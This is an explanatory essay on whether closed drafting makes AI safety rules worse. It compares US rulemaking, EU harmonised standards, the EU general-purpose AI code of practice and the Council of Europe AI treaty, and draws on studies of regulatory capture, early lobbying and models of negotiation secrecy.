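# Closed drafting, public comment and the quality of AI safety rules

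## How rules for AI are drafted and what counts as a worse rule

Closed drafting means writing the first full text of a rule in a group whose meetings and papers are not public. Outsiders see the text once it is complete, and then usually have a fixed period to comment. Governments and standards bodies have long written rules this way in other fields. They now do the same for artificial intelligence, producing binding laws, technical standards, voluntary codes and treaties.

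People disagree about whether this sequence makes the rules worse. Some critics say regulated companies end up writing the text when few others are watching. Defenders reply that negotiators can make concessions in private that publicity would prevent. Others worry less about secrecy than about who takes part and what record they leave. They are all talking about particular procedures, which differ more than the word "closed" suggests.

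### A US agency rule

Congress often legislates in broad terms and leaves a federal agency to supply the detail. The agency's staff settle the rule's scope and first wording during the pre-proposal stage, before the public sees a draft. If the rule is "significant", the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, also reviews the draft before the public sees it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), OIRA checks the draft against the President's policy, examines the cost-benefit analysis and collects the views of other agencies. According to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), significant rules include those with an economic effect of at least $100 million and those that raise novel legal or policy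 issues. A rule on AI could easily raise such issues.

The agency then starts notice-and-comment by publishing a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone interested may send written comments, usually for 30 to 90 days. Under the statute, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency can meet the notice requirement by publishing just a description of the subjects and issues instead of the proposed terms.

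Commenters have no vote, but the agency must consider what they send and publish its responses and a statement of the rule's basis with the final text. A person harmed by the rule can sue, and judges can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required step. Agencies can skip notice-and-comment for guidance, for rules involving foreign affairs, and where they find good cause. The exception for guidance matters for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and write guidance on their safety.

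### A European harmonised standard

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, sets general duties for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The engineering detail goes into harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. The AI standards are written by CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021, and experts apply to join it through their national body.

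The European Commission starts the process and judges the result, but it does not write the text. In its 2026 reply to an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials were in JTC 21. They attend as observers, who cannot vote, and explain the law to the experts. Working papers stay inside the committee. Outsiders can comment once the draft reaches public enquiry, when the national bodies also vote on it.

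EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to complete this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for the quality management system that the Act requires of high-risk providers. The Commission made its original request in May 2023, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. The first text for general comment went to enquiry about 29 months later, on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. The German comment period ran from 20 February to 20 April 2026, according to DIN's listing, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The formal approval vote closed 52 days after the German deadline, on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

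The European Commission's decision on the standard appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert. Citation there gives a standard its legal force. A provider who follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, and the Commission says public authorities must then prove non-compliance.

CEN lists considering and replying to comments among its duties under the EU's standardisation regulation, but the national bodies still make the decision. A government or the European Parliament can object after a standard is cited, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

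### An EU code of practice

General-purpose AI models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, come under a different instrument, a code of practice. Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an account from March 2025, midway through the process, reports that independent experts drafted the code as chairs and vice-chairs. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising the Act, appointed them.

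A public consultation on general-purpose AI drew more than 430 responses. Nearly 1,000 participants then joined the opening plenary on 30 September 2024 and divided into four working groups. The chairs published successive drafts, the second on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. Participants could respond in meetings or in writing within two weeks. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Member states followed the work through a board of their representatives, and foreign public bodies sent observers.

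Outsiders therefore saw the text several times while the chairs could still change it, which neither the American nor the standards procedure guarantees. The obligation to commenters was looser, though. The Commission promised participants access to information and a chance to contribute, but its account includes no duty to answer comments in writing. The Commission has since endorsed the code, but following it does not give developers a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards confer.

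### A treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Government delegates negotiated the text in a committee, and the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* describes that committee's composition and meetings. By the time the committee ended, fourteen other states, including the United States and Japan, had observer status. Companies took part under partnership agreements with the organisation, and civil society groups and universities could apply to become observers.

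The committee first met in April 2022 and held its tenth session in March 2024. The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty that May, and the first states signed in September. Outsiders could read working drafts in 2023, while the states were still negotiating. They can also look up the agenda, participants and decisions of every session, and a meeting report for all but the first.

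American agencies must publish responses to comments, but the delegates had no similar duty. Even the US officials among them were exempt, because the American statute excludes foreign affairs. The check comes afterwards, when each government decides whether to sign and ratify.

### Three meanings of "closed"

People who call a process closed may be complaining that only certain people can write or vote, that outsiders cannot attend meetings or read the minutes and working papers, or that no text is published until a full draft exists.

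A drafting process can be closed in some ways and open in others. Of the four bodies, a US agency has the most restricted membership, since only its own staff write, and it publishes late, but it must answer comments in public. JTC 21 admits experts from industry, universities and civil society but keeps its papers private. The chairs of the code let very few people write the text but published drafts early and often. In the treaty committee, governments controlled the text, but anyone can find out which delegates attended.

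Closed drafting here means that meetings and papers are secret. The other two often accompany it, and reformers tend to ask for changes to all three at once. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, wanted the Commission to publish the minutes and the experts' affiliations, and also to secure a better balance of interests on the committee. The first demand concerns secrecy and the second membership, and either could be met without the other. The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) she still pressed for more openness.

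### Four yardsticks for a worse rule

One rule can be worse than another because it prevents less harm or takes longer to prevent it. It can also be technically worse, if its requirements don't make sense as engineering or nobody can check them. Under the Commission's checklist for AI standards, for instance, tests should be reproducible and wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

A sound rule can still fail to protect people. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, could serve for the Act's quality management duty. It decided against this because the standard is based on a different understanding of risk and has a different overall objective.

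Negotiators tend to care most about adoption, which means signature and ratification for a treaty, participation and adherence by developers for a voluntary code, and compliance for a binding rule. The last measure is whether the people affected had a fair say, which requires a chance to comment while the text could still change. This concerns the procedure, so a text can do well on protection, soundness and adoption even if the procedure was unfair. Some people value a fair say for its own sake, while others value it only so far as it improves the other three, and the two groups will read the same evidence differently.

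The criteria for judging a rule can conflict, as they did for the European standards in 2025. CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards, but the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 their technical boards asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would still go to the working groups and to public enquiry. But if a draft did well at enquiry and skipped the formal vote, the comments would wait for the next version, so the first version could go into use with a flaw that a commenter had correctly identified.

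Late standards can also delay protection. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), reached enquiry only in May 2026. In July, EU legislators postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, as set out in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The recitals of the amending law, Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. A shortcut that denies commenters a say might therefore bring protection forward. The size of that trade-off is unclear, because the recitals do not attribute the delay to wide participation, and EN 18286 did go through a formal vote.

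### Why comparison is hard

Comparing the quality of rules from closed and open processes can mislead, because drafters do not choose secrecy at random. They tend to choose it when the stakes are high and the parties far apart. Suppose a body negotiates its ten most contested rules in private and ten routine ones in public. If contested rules come out weaker under any procedure, the private batch will look worse even though privacy had no effect. High stakes can also bias the comparison in favor of secrecy, by attracting better experts and more official attention to the rules drafted in private.

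No one randomly assigns AI rules to closed drafting or public comment, and researchers cannot read the text that the other procedure would have produced. They can compare successive drafts or match similar rules, which helps, but neither method can rule out every other explanation for the differences they find. Time is also a problem for AI rules. Providers have been able to rely on EN 18286 only since October 2026, which is too short a period to learn how much harm it prevents.

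Regulatory capture raises a further difficulty. The term refers to a rule or regulator serving the regulated industry instead of the public because of the industry's influence. It is tempting to diagnose it by comparing what companies asked for with what they got. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that shortcut. In their definition the shift away from the public interest must be consistent or repeated, and it must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To claim capture, a critic should therefore

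- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong,
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and
- show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

If an AI standard let developers test their own systems, as developers had urged, that match alone would be little evidence that industry had captured the drafters. The drafters may have found too few outside testers with the necessary skill, or judged that self-testing would bring safer products to market sooner. Carpenter (2013), in the chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, explains more generally that a correlation between decisions and industry wishes may reflect ordinary representation, a reasonable weighting of other facts about the firms, or public and industry interests that coincide on that point.

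Even famous evidence can fail this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law regulating railroads, because the regulator would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as a sign of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records a prediction and contains no direct evidence of what the regulator did.

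They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's benefit, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely. They use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where industry weakens a rule until it is less strict than the law intended or the public interest requires. This kind is the most relevant to complaints about AI rules, since critics usually fear that requirements will be too lenient.

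Carpenter and Moss concede that a standard this high may lead researchers to miss real cases of capture. Closed drafting makes that more likely, because the third requirement calls for evidence of who pressed for what, and researchers would look for it in minutes and affiliations. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no documents showing the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and that the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each one. Failure to prove capture in such a committee is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

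## The case against closed drafting

Critics of closed drafting argue that the participants make the most important choices before anyone else reads the text: what problem the rule addresses, which remedies to include and roughly how strict the requirements will be. Outsiders then comment on a nearly finished rule. If regulated companies had more influence over the draft than their critics did, a comment period comes too late to correct the imbalance.

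The argument does not depend on bribery or bad faith. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), compared notice-and-comment to Kabuki theatre, a stylised performance of something that really happens elsewhere. By his account, cited in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), it happens in meetings with trade associations, at roundtables, and through ideas that officials float in speeches or leak to the trade press. Before a US agency publishes its proposal, private communications between officials and interested parties about the pending rule, known as ex parte contacts, are generally legal, and the agency need not record them.

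### Why early choices tend to last

The people who draft a rule decide what everyone else will argue about. Suppose a private group writing an AI standard settles on having developers test their own systems. Most commenters will then discuss how often developers should test and what they should record. Anyone who wants outside testers has to persuade the group that the basic premise of its draft is wrong.

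Lobbyists can also use the early stage to keep a subject off the agenda. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee calls this "agenda blocking" and uses "agenda building" for efforts to shape what a proposal contains. Blocking is harder for outsiders to notice, because an agency that drops an idea early usually leaves them no text to comment on.

Once a text exists, it can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, then asking them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Negotiating a rule is very different from guessing an unfamiliar number, and drafters know far more about their subject than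 the volunteers did.

Lobbyists nevertheless behave as if first drafts matter. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months leading a team that turned the company's operating practices into a 300-page draft regulation, with a preamble. The company gave it to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own work, and the corporate official thought it had "a tremendous impact". A lawyer who recommended supplying draft language said that whatever the agency leaves in "reflects your thinking". When officials start from a company's text, each clause stays in unless they find a reason to delete it.

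Compromise makes a draft even harder to change. Members of a drafting group may accept a clause they dislike because they won a different one. If a commenter later makes a persuasive case for dropping the clause they won, they will want something in return. The group can renegotiate or reject the comment, and rejecting it is easier. In a 1975 study of US mining regulation, which Yackee cites, the legal scholar Peter Strauss warned that consultation before the comment period could weaken the public procedure by "encouraging all compromises to be made in advance".

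*Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how unions and employers bargained over a workplace rule on concrete and masonry, and agreed on how high a free-standing wall could be before it needed temporary supports. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) accepted their figure, although it differed from the agency's own proposal and from the testimony of its expert witnesses. The two sides were bargaining over a proposal that anyone could read, but a private group can reach an equally firm bargain before outsiders know that the issue exists.

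Officials may also resist changing a proposal because they have already put so much work into it. William West interviewed officials who had worked on 42 randomly selected federal regulations and concluded that this effort discouraged fundamental changes.

### The logical outgrowth doctrine

American courts also make it harder for an agency to change a rule after proposing it. Under the logical outgrowth doctrine, a final rule may differ from the proposal only in ways that interested parties could have anticipated. An agency that goes further risks losing in court unless it publishes a new proposal and takes comments again. In 2005, for example, a federal appeals court struck down an EPA rule on pollution monitoring because the agency had reversed its position after the comment period.

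The doctrine protects commenters from a final rule they never had a chance to discuss. But it also gives officials a strong reason to settle everything before publication. Wagner and colleagues argue that officials therefore work closely with the companies most likely to sue, to avoid having to make large changes later.

They also suggest that the doctrine makes some comments easier to accept than others. A company that has talked to the agency for years can use the comment period to weaken details of the rule, and small changes raise no legal problem. A public interest group that comes to the text late may object to its basic approach. Accepting that objection could force the agency to begin a second round of comments, so the agency may find it quicker to reject the objection and risk a lawsuit.

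The doctrine does not apply to European standards committees or treaty negotiators, but a tight timetable can also discourage late changes. The 2025 shortcut for delayed European AI standards could have this effect.

### Information capture

A company can gain influence by giving officials technical information, even when all of it is true. Wendy Wagner, a law professor who co-wrote both studies of US agencies cited above, uses "information capture" to mean control gained through the volume or complexity of the information a party supplies. No rule limits how much one party can send to an agency, which must consider all of it, and each detailed point carries a small threat of a lawsuit.

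When a company sends material to officials, other groups have to pay experts to read it. Many cannot afford to, so they drop out or concentrate on a few rules, and officials lose people who might have found mistakes in the material. Closed drafting adds to the cost because groups that join later must also work out the reasons for choices that insiders watched officials make.

Some of this may be deliberate. In 1978 the economists Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam described how a regulated firm could choose which facts to disclose and, if delay was useful, send the agency more information than it could absorb. They wrote that if the law forced the firm to hand over something damaging, its best tactic was to bury it "in a mountain of irrelevant material".

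Publishing drafts earlier would not solve this problem, because a company can overwhelm officials during a public comment period too. In one EPA rule on chemical testing, two commenters raised 71 issues. AI rules seem especially vulnerable to this, since developers know things about their own models that officials and campaigners may be able to learn only from them.

### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows why critics care so much about the first draft. Suppose that, on a strictness scale from 0 to 100, public interest groups want a rule at 100 and industry wants one at 20. If the two sides have equal weight in a private drafting group, the draft comes out at 60.

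The group publishes a draft that scores 60 and receives comments that average 80. It revises the text enough to close a fifth of the 20-point gap, so the final rule scores 64.

Now suppose industry has only a quarter of the weight in drafting. The draft is then three quarters of 100 plus one quarter of 20, or 80, before anyone comments, and it stays at 80 after the same comments.

| Industry's weight in the room | First draft | Average comment | Final rule |
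|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 60 | 80 | 64 |
| One quarter | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Commenters could not make up this difference by being more demanding. If the group closed only a fifth of the gap between its draft and the comments, the comments would have to average 160, on a scale that stops at 100, to raise the draft from 60 to 80. If the group closed the whole gap, comments averaging 80 would produce a final rule of 80 from either draft. The critics' case therefore depends heavily on how far drafters move after publication.

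It also depends on whether the strictest rule would protect people best. Industry may want 20 partly because it knows some of the stricter requirements would not work, in which case a rule at 60 might protect people better than a rule at 80. These results also come from the weights alone, so the same people with the same influence could write the same draft in public. Secrecy weakens the rule here only if it gives industry more weight or lets members concede things they would not concede in public.

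### Who contacted the EPA about toxic air pollution

The fullest count of early contacts comes from Wagner and colleagues, who studied 90 rules the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009 on toxic air pollution from industries such as boat building and coke production. Congress had told the agency to base the limits on the cleanest existing plants in each industry, so its staff needed detailed knowledge of industrial processes. Law students coded the agency's indexes of letters, calls and meetings, many of which took place years before the EPA proposed the rules.

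Industry averaged 84 informal contacts with the EPA per rule before publication. It also averaged 86 written exchanges per rule that arose from the agency's formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine informal contacts and public interest groups averaged 0.7, so industry had about 120 informal contacts for every one by public interest groups. (The published ratio is 170 or more, which does not follow from the published averages.) The EPA started more than a third of the informal written exchanges with industry.

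The imbalance was smaller once the public could comment. Industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule and public interest groups sent 2.4, a ratio of about 15 to one. Industry commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half. Few people outside the affected industries paid attention. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules, often after the comment period had closed.

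These counts support the claim that the private stage was more one-sided than the public one. They do not measure how much the companies changed the proposals, because the researchers had no draft from before the companies became involved. The researchers compared each proposal with the final rule and found that 83% of the significant changes weakened the rule. But that comparison covers the comment period rather than the private stage, and the researchers could not reliably separate large changes from small ones.

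The authors doubt that the EPA expected pressure and began with stricter drafts than it wanted. Courts examine each objection separately and give an agency no credit for splitting the difference overall, and officials could not know in advance how many companies would object. The authors also doubt that White House review corrected the balance. Steven Croley, another legal scholar, had found that 56% of the review office's meetings about rules were with industry alone, and 10% with public interest groups alone.

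Lawsuits provide some evidence about the rules themselves. Six of the 90 rules reached a court judgment, and environmental groups successfully challenged five of them. In some of these cases the judges sharply criticised the EPA for failing to protect public health as the law required. Because the judges were applying the statute, their decisions are better evidence of weak rules than a campaigner's complaint. But environmental groups presumably sued where they had strong cases, so the other 84 rules may have been sounder. The courts also did not decide whether private contacts had caused the failures.

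### Three agencies with different habits

The air toxics rules came from one programme at one agency. Wagner and colleagues later compared 125 rules from the early 1980s to 2009: 38 EPA rules that required companies to test chemicals, 39 OSHA rules on workplace hazards and 48 broadcasting rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). They again relied mainly on the agencies' records and added a dozen detailed case studies.

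The chemical testing rules fit the critics' account best. Fifty-five percent of the recorded contacts took place before the proposal, when public interest groups made up only 4% of the participants. These groups took no part at any stage in 31 of the 38 rules. In the three rules the researchers examined closely, the EPA either relied on industry to develop the proposal or worked out its content with companies through meetings and exchanged drafts.

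The Natural Resources Defense Council, the main environmental group involved, seems to have accepted early negotiation. It sued the EPA for not publishing a negotiated text for comment, and won in 1984. The judge thought the talks were better than "blind, often impractical, bureaucratic blundering" and did not object to them, provided that the public could comment afterwards.

At OSHA, by contrast, only 21% of recorded participation came before the proposal. Most took place during the comment period and at public hearings, where the parties could cross-examine witnesses. Labor groups commented on 87% of the rules.

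But the records were incomplete. For example, while OSHA was considering an emergency standard for formaldehyde in the early 1980s, a senior health official met every month with a lawyer for the industry's trade association. Union representatives asked for meetings several times and received no reply. None of the industry meetings appears in the agency's index, so a researcher counting only logged contacts would have missed them.

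Although access was unequal at the start, OSHA's later responses to comments on formaldehyde leaned toward protecting workers. The agency rejected important industry arguments once unions, academics and its own experts had put their evidence on the record. But this openness produced a record of about 30,000 pages for the formaldehyde rule alone, and Wagner and colleagues worry that OSHA deliberates so thoroughly that it accomplishes very little.

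The FCC often avoids the problem of a fixed first text by publishing questions before it has a definite plan. Congress's audit office found that only 390 of 3,408 FCC rules from 1990 to 2007 included the text of the proposal. Outsiders could therefore comment while the agency was still choosing an approach. Recorded participation before the first notice made up 9% of the total for the FCC rules, although the FCC may not have logged all its early contacts.

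Private lobbying continued, however. More than half of the FCC's recorded ex parte contacts took place after the comment period, and critics complain that its open-ended notices help well-funded insiders who can follow a proceeding to the end. When an agency postpones its first draft, the lobbying may simply happen later.

The Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, is evidence that industry can dominate early talks even when a rule gets public attention. It was among the best-known US financial reforms after the 2008 crisis. According to Wagner and colleagues, *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), Kimberly Krawiec's study of the rule's drafting, found that agencies had extensive contact with the financial industry before the proposal, more than with other affected groups, and that the industry's position was largely united.

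### Private lobbying at seven transport agencies

Counting contacts cannot establish whether they helped the people who made them. Yackee tried to measure this for 19 rules at seven US transport-related agencies. Each rule began with an advance notice, in which the agency describes a subject and asks questions before it writes a proposal. The notices gave her a public, pre-proposal starting point, which the EPA studies lacked.

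Her team read a sample of 230 comments on the advance notices and recorded whether each commenter wanted more regulation, less or about the same. They then coded whether the agency had moved toward more or less regulation by the time it published a proposal or withdrew the idea. They also telephoned the commenters, and 133 agreed to answer questions. Of the 126 who answered the question about private contact, 49 said they had communicated with officials outside their written comments.

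Those who had private contact were more likely to see the agency move in the direction they wanted. After adjusting for whether Congress had required the advance notice and whether the White House had reviewed the proposal, Yackee estimated that the probability rose from 58% to 82%. The association held when she also accounted for other lobbying tactics, such as going through members of Congress, and for how complex or important the rule was.

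Yackee also found signs of agenda blocking. Private contact raised the estimated probability of a favorable shift by 41 percentage points for the seven rules that agencies eventually withdrew, compared with 18 points for the 12 rules they completed. The estimate for withdrawn rules is based on only 41 respondents, and she treats both figures as suggestive.

Her results fit less well with the idea that industry dominates early lobbying. Of the people who reported private contact, 31% came from businesses, 31% from groups such as charities, universities and unions, and 39% from governments, mostly state transport departments. The government participants thought their contacts had the most effect, and the businesses thought theirs had the least. Private access may help whoever has it, and a wider range of people had it in transport than at the EPA.

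The study has important limits. Yackee measured only the direction in which a rule moved, so a trivial concession and a major one could count the same. She also surveyed only people who had sent written comments. Most importantly, people did not receive meetings at random. Officials may have preferred to talk to those they already agreed with, in which case the meetings would not have caused those people's success.

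### What specialists said about AI companies

There is less research on early influence over AI rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how companies might capture it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy and nine information management. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

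These interviews are now mainly of historical interest because the experts gave their views before the EU had finished its code of practice or cited any AI standard. The experts named many of the same channels that researchers had described at older agencies, but the researchers did not measure whether a company had changed a particular rule.

### Influence or expertise?

Defenders of early contact explain these patterns by saying that officials talk to companies because companies know things that officials need. A long-serving EPA employee told Wagner and colleagues that manufacturers knew far more about the toxicity of their own chemicals than the agency's toxicologists did. Another official, quoted in the air toxics study, said that without industry's help the staff would be consulting textbooks and "writing rules that are ridiculous". On this view, 84 contacts might all be useful technical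 conversations, and a rule written without them could be stricter on paper but protect fewer people.

The air toxics study cannot settle the matter because its count does not separate useful answers from successful demands. Yackee's survey offers slightly better evidence. People with private contacts were 52% more likely than other participants to have given officials data or scientific studies, which supports the expertise explanation. They were also 62% more likely to have supplied language for the rule, which could have been technical help or an attempt to write it. Yackee did not know whether they had provided this material in private, and she did not assess its quality.

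Industry submitted nearly all the comments on the chemical testing rules, and nobody opposed those comments, yet the EPA rejected 56% of them and clearly accepted only 24%. The agency's scientists may have judged the requests on their merits and found most of them weak. Or the EPA may have conceded what mattered most before it published the proposals, leaving it little more to concede. Wagner and colleagues say they cannot rule out either explanation from their evidence.

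The evidence from individual cases is mixed. For one of the chemical testing rules, the EPA brought in a large team of its own scientists, made the requirements stricter than those it had worked out with industry, and then rejected the companies' objections. The agency seems to have used industry's knowledge while keeping its own judgment. The formaldehyde meetings look worse, because a need for information could explain why an OSHA official met an industry lawyer every month, but not why nobody answered the unions, whose members worked with the chemical.

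Expertise is therefore a good reason to consult companies, but not to consult only them. Officials who depend on a company's data can still ask an independent scientist to check it, as OSHA did when it hired outside experts. None of these studies had all three things researchers would need to find out what the private talks changed: dated drafts from before publication, a record of who supplied what between drafts, and an independent view of whether each change made technical sense.

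## The case for closed drafting

Defenders of closed drafting can accept that industry gets early access to drafters. They argue that people negotiate and reason worse in front of an audience. A negotiator whose supporters can follow every exchange has to look tough. If she gives up one demand to win another, they hear about the loss at once and may never credit her with the gain. She also has good reason not to admit doubt, since an opponent can quote it back to her.

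Suppose an AI developer would accept outside testing of its models if campaigners gave it longer to fix the faults that testers find. Neither side wants to offer this in public, because the developer would be conceding that its own tests are not enough and the campaigners would be letting faulty models stay in use. In private, they might agree quickly. One of the developer's engineers might also tell the drafting group which failures the company's tests miss. This would help the group write a better rule, but few company lawyers would let her disclose it if the minutes were going to be published.

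Governments want privacy for similar reasons, as the United States did when it asked for a closed drafting group in the AI treaty talks. (Keeping technical details from hostile states is a separate argument.)

### Why negotiators posture

The political scientist David Stasavage formally modeled the point about toughness in *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004). In the model, representatives bargain for constituents who do not know whether their representative shares their preferences. Representatives also know more than constituents do about which policies would work.

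When representatives negotiate in public, constituents see the position each one takes, and refusing to compromise is a way to prove loyalty. A representative may therefore hold out even when he knows a compromise would serve his constituents better, so talks break down more often. In closed negotiations, constituents see only the result and cannot tell who conceded what, so a representative gains much less from posturing.

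In the model, secrecy also makes it hard for constituents to catch a representative who follows his own preferences instead of theirs. Constituents should therefore want open meetings when they seriously doubt their representative, and closed meetings when deadlock is the greater danger. Stasavage argues that this pattern fits eighteenth-century disputes about publicity in national parliaments and a more recent dispute about opening meetings of EU ministers. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how often it decides the outcome.

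Negotiators may posture even when nobody doubts their loyalty. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, the economists John Fingleton and Michael Raith modelled negotiators who differ in how well they judge what the other side wants. In the model, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when the people they represent can watch, because they want to appear skilled.

### A deal that only happens in private

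A simple example shows what privacy can achieve and what can go wrong. Two negotiators would each gain 4 from a deal that requires both to make a concession. Each would lose 5 by conceding in public, because supporters would be angry, but only 1 by conceding in private.

Both refuse in public because each would end up with 4 minus 5, or −1. They agree in private, where each gets 4 minus 1, or 3, so privacy makes them better off by 6 in total.

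If a third party who is not in the room loses 10 from the deal, the negotiators still agree in private, because their own payoffs have not changed. But the total falls from 6 to −4.

| Outcome | Each negotiator | Absent party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public talks, no deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private deal that affects nobody else | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Private deal that costs the absent party 10 | 3 | −10 | −4 |

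Publicity would have prevented the harmful deal, but also the harmless one. Giving the third party a representative who can refuse a deal works better. The harmful deal then fails, because the two negotiators have only 6 to offer and the third party would lose 10. If the loss were 4, they could compensate the third party in full and still have 2 left to share.

Privacy therefore helps when the people a rule would harm have a representative in the negotiations who will defend them and can block a deal. A representative who can object but not block the deal is less useful. For a standard on AI used in hiring, the people harmed might include job applicants whom a faulty system rejects and small companies that cannot afford the required tests.

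Another assumption in the example is that the public penalty of 5 is an obstacle to avoid. Supporters may be angry because they mistake a sensible compromise for a betrayal, in which case privacy spares the negotiators an unfair punishment. But sometimes supporters are right to be angry, for example when the deal is worth 4 to the negotiator and nothing to the people she represents. Privacy then protects her from justified anger.

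Trade disputes provide some evidence about how private talks affect absent parties. The World Trade Organization encourages governments to settle disputes in private consultations before its judges rule. In *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, Jeffrey Kucik and Krzysztof Pelc examined how trade in the disputed products changed in cases from 1995 onwards. After private settlements, the complaining country gained more than other member countries did. They found no such advantage after public rulings, and a smaller one when other countries had joined the talks as third parties. This fits the example well, although lost trade is much easier to measure than harm from a weak AI rule.

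### When watching an expert backfires

Many drafters take part because of their expertise, and they have professional reputations to protect. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguished between revealing what an expert decided and revealing how the decision turned out. In his model, revealing results helps the person relying on the expert, but revealing decisions can make the expert's advice worse.

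To illustrate Prat's numbers, suppose an expert has to judge whether a new AI system is dangerous or safe, and both are equally likely. The expert is also equally likely to be good or bad and does not know which. A good expert always recognises a dangerous system but can only guess when the system is safe, while a bad expert guesses every time.

If outsiders learn only whether the expert was right, the expert does best by reporting honestly. A good expert is then right three quarters of the time and a bad expert half the time, so on average the advice is right five times in eight.

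Now suppose outsiders also learn what the expert said. An expert who calls a dangerous system safe must be a bad one, because good experts never make that mistake. But an expert who calls a safe system dangerous looks no worse than before, since good and bad experts make that mistake equally often. A warning is therefore always better for the expert's reputation, whatever the expert thinks. Experts stop reporting honestly and give the same answer every time, so their advice is right only half the time.

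The damage depends on how uneven the good expert's skill is. If good experts also recognised safe systems at least three quarters of the time, they would report honestly even in public. Outsiders would then benefit from seeing the decision, because it would help them tell good experts from bad ones.

Prat compares his result to the US Supreme Court's reasoning in 1974, when it accepted that presidents may keep some conversations confidential. The court thought that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances".

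Experts are most tempted to conform when outsiders can see a decision but not yet its results, because only the fear of being proved wrong stops them from conforming. Prat therefore expects governments to keep deliberations secret at first and release them later. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, withholds working papers until officials have carried out the decision.

This advice fits AI rules poorly because their results may take years to appear. If drafters' arguments stayed secret until then, outsiders would learn who had argued for what too late to use it in a comment. Also, the expert in the model wants only to look competent, whereas a drafter who works for a developer may want a lenient rule. Hiding that drafter's decisions would then hide bias as well as honest doubt.

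Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that even revealing results can do harm when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose a system has a one in five chance of being dangerous, a missed danger does 10 units of harm, and a false alarm does 1. Calling the system safe has an expected harm of 2, and warning about it has an expected harm of 0.8, so the expert should warn. But if outsiders will judge the expert by whether the prediction came true, the expert has an incentive to call the system safe, because that prediction will be right four times in five.

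### Constitutions written in private and in public

Some constitutions have been drafted in secret. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995) argues that secrecy leads delegates to bargain more over their own interests, because they have less need to present each proposal as good for the country. He also argues that secrecy improves the discussions they do have on the merits, because delegates can change their minds without embarrassment.

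Elster's main examples are the Philadelphia convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787 and the French assembly of 1789 to 1791. The Americans met in secret, and James Madison, one of the delegates, later said this meant that "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" once he had stopped believing them. He thought the delegates would never have agreed on a constitution if they had met in public.

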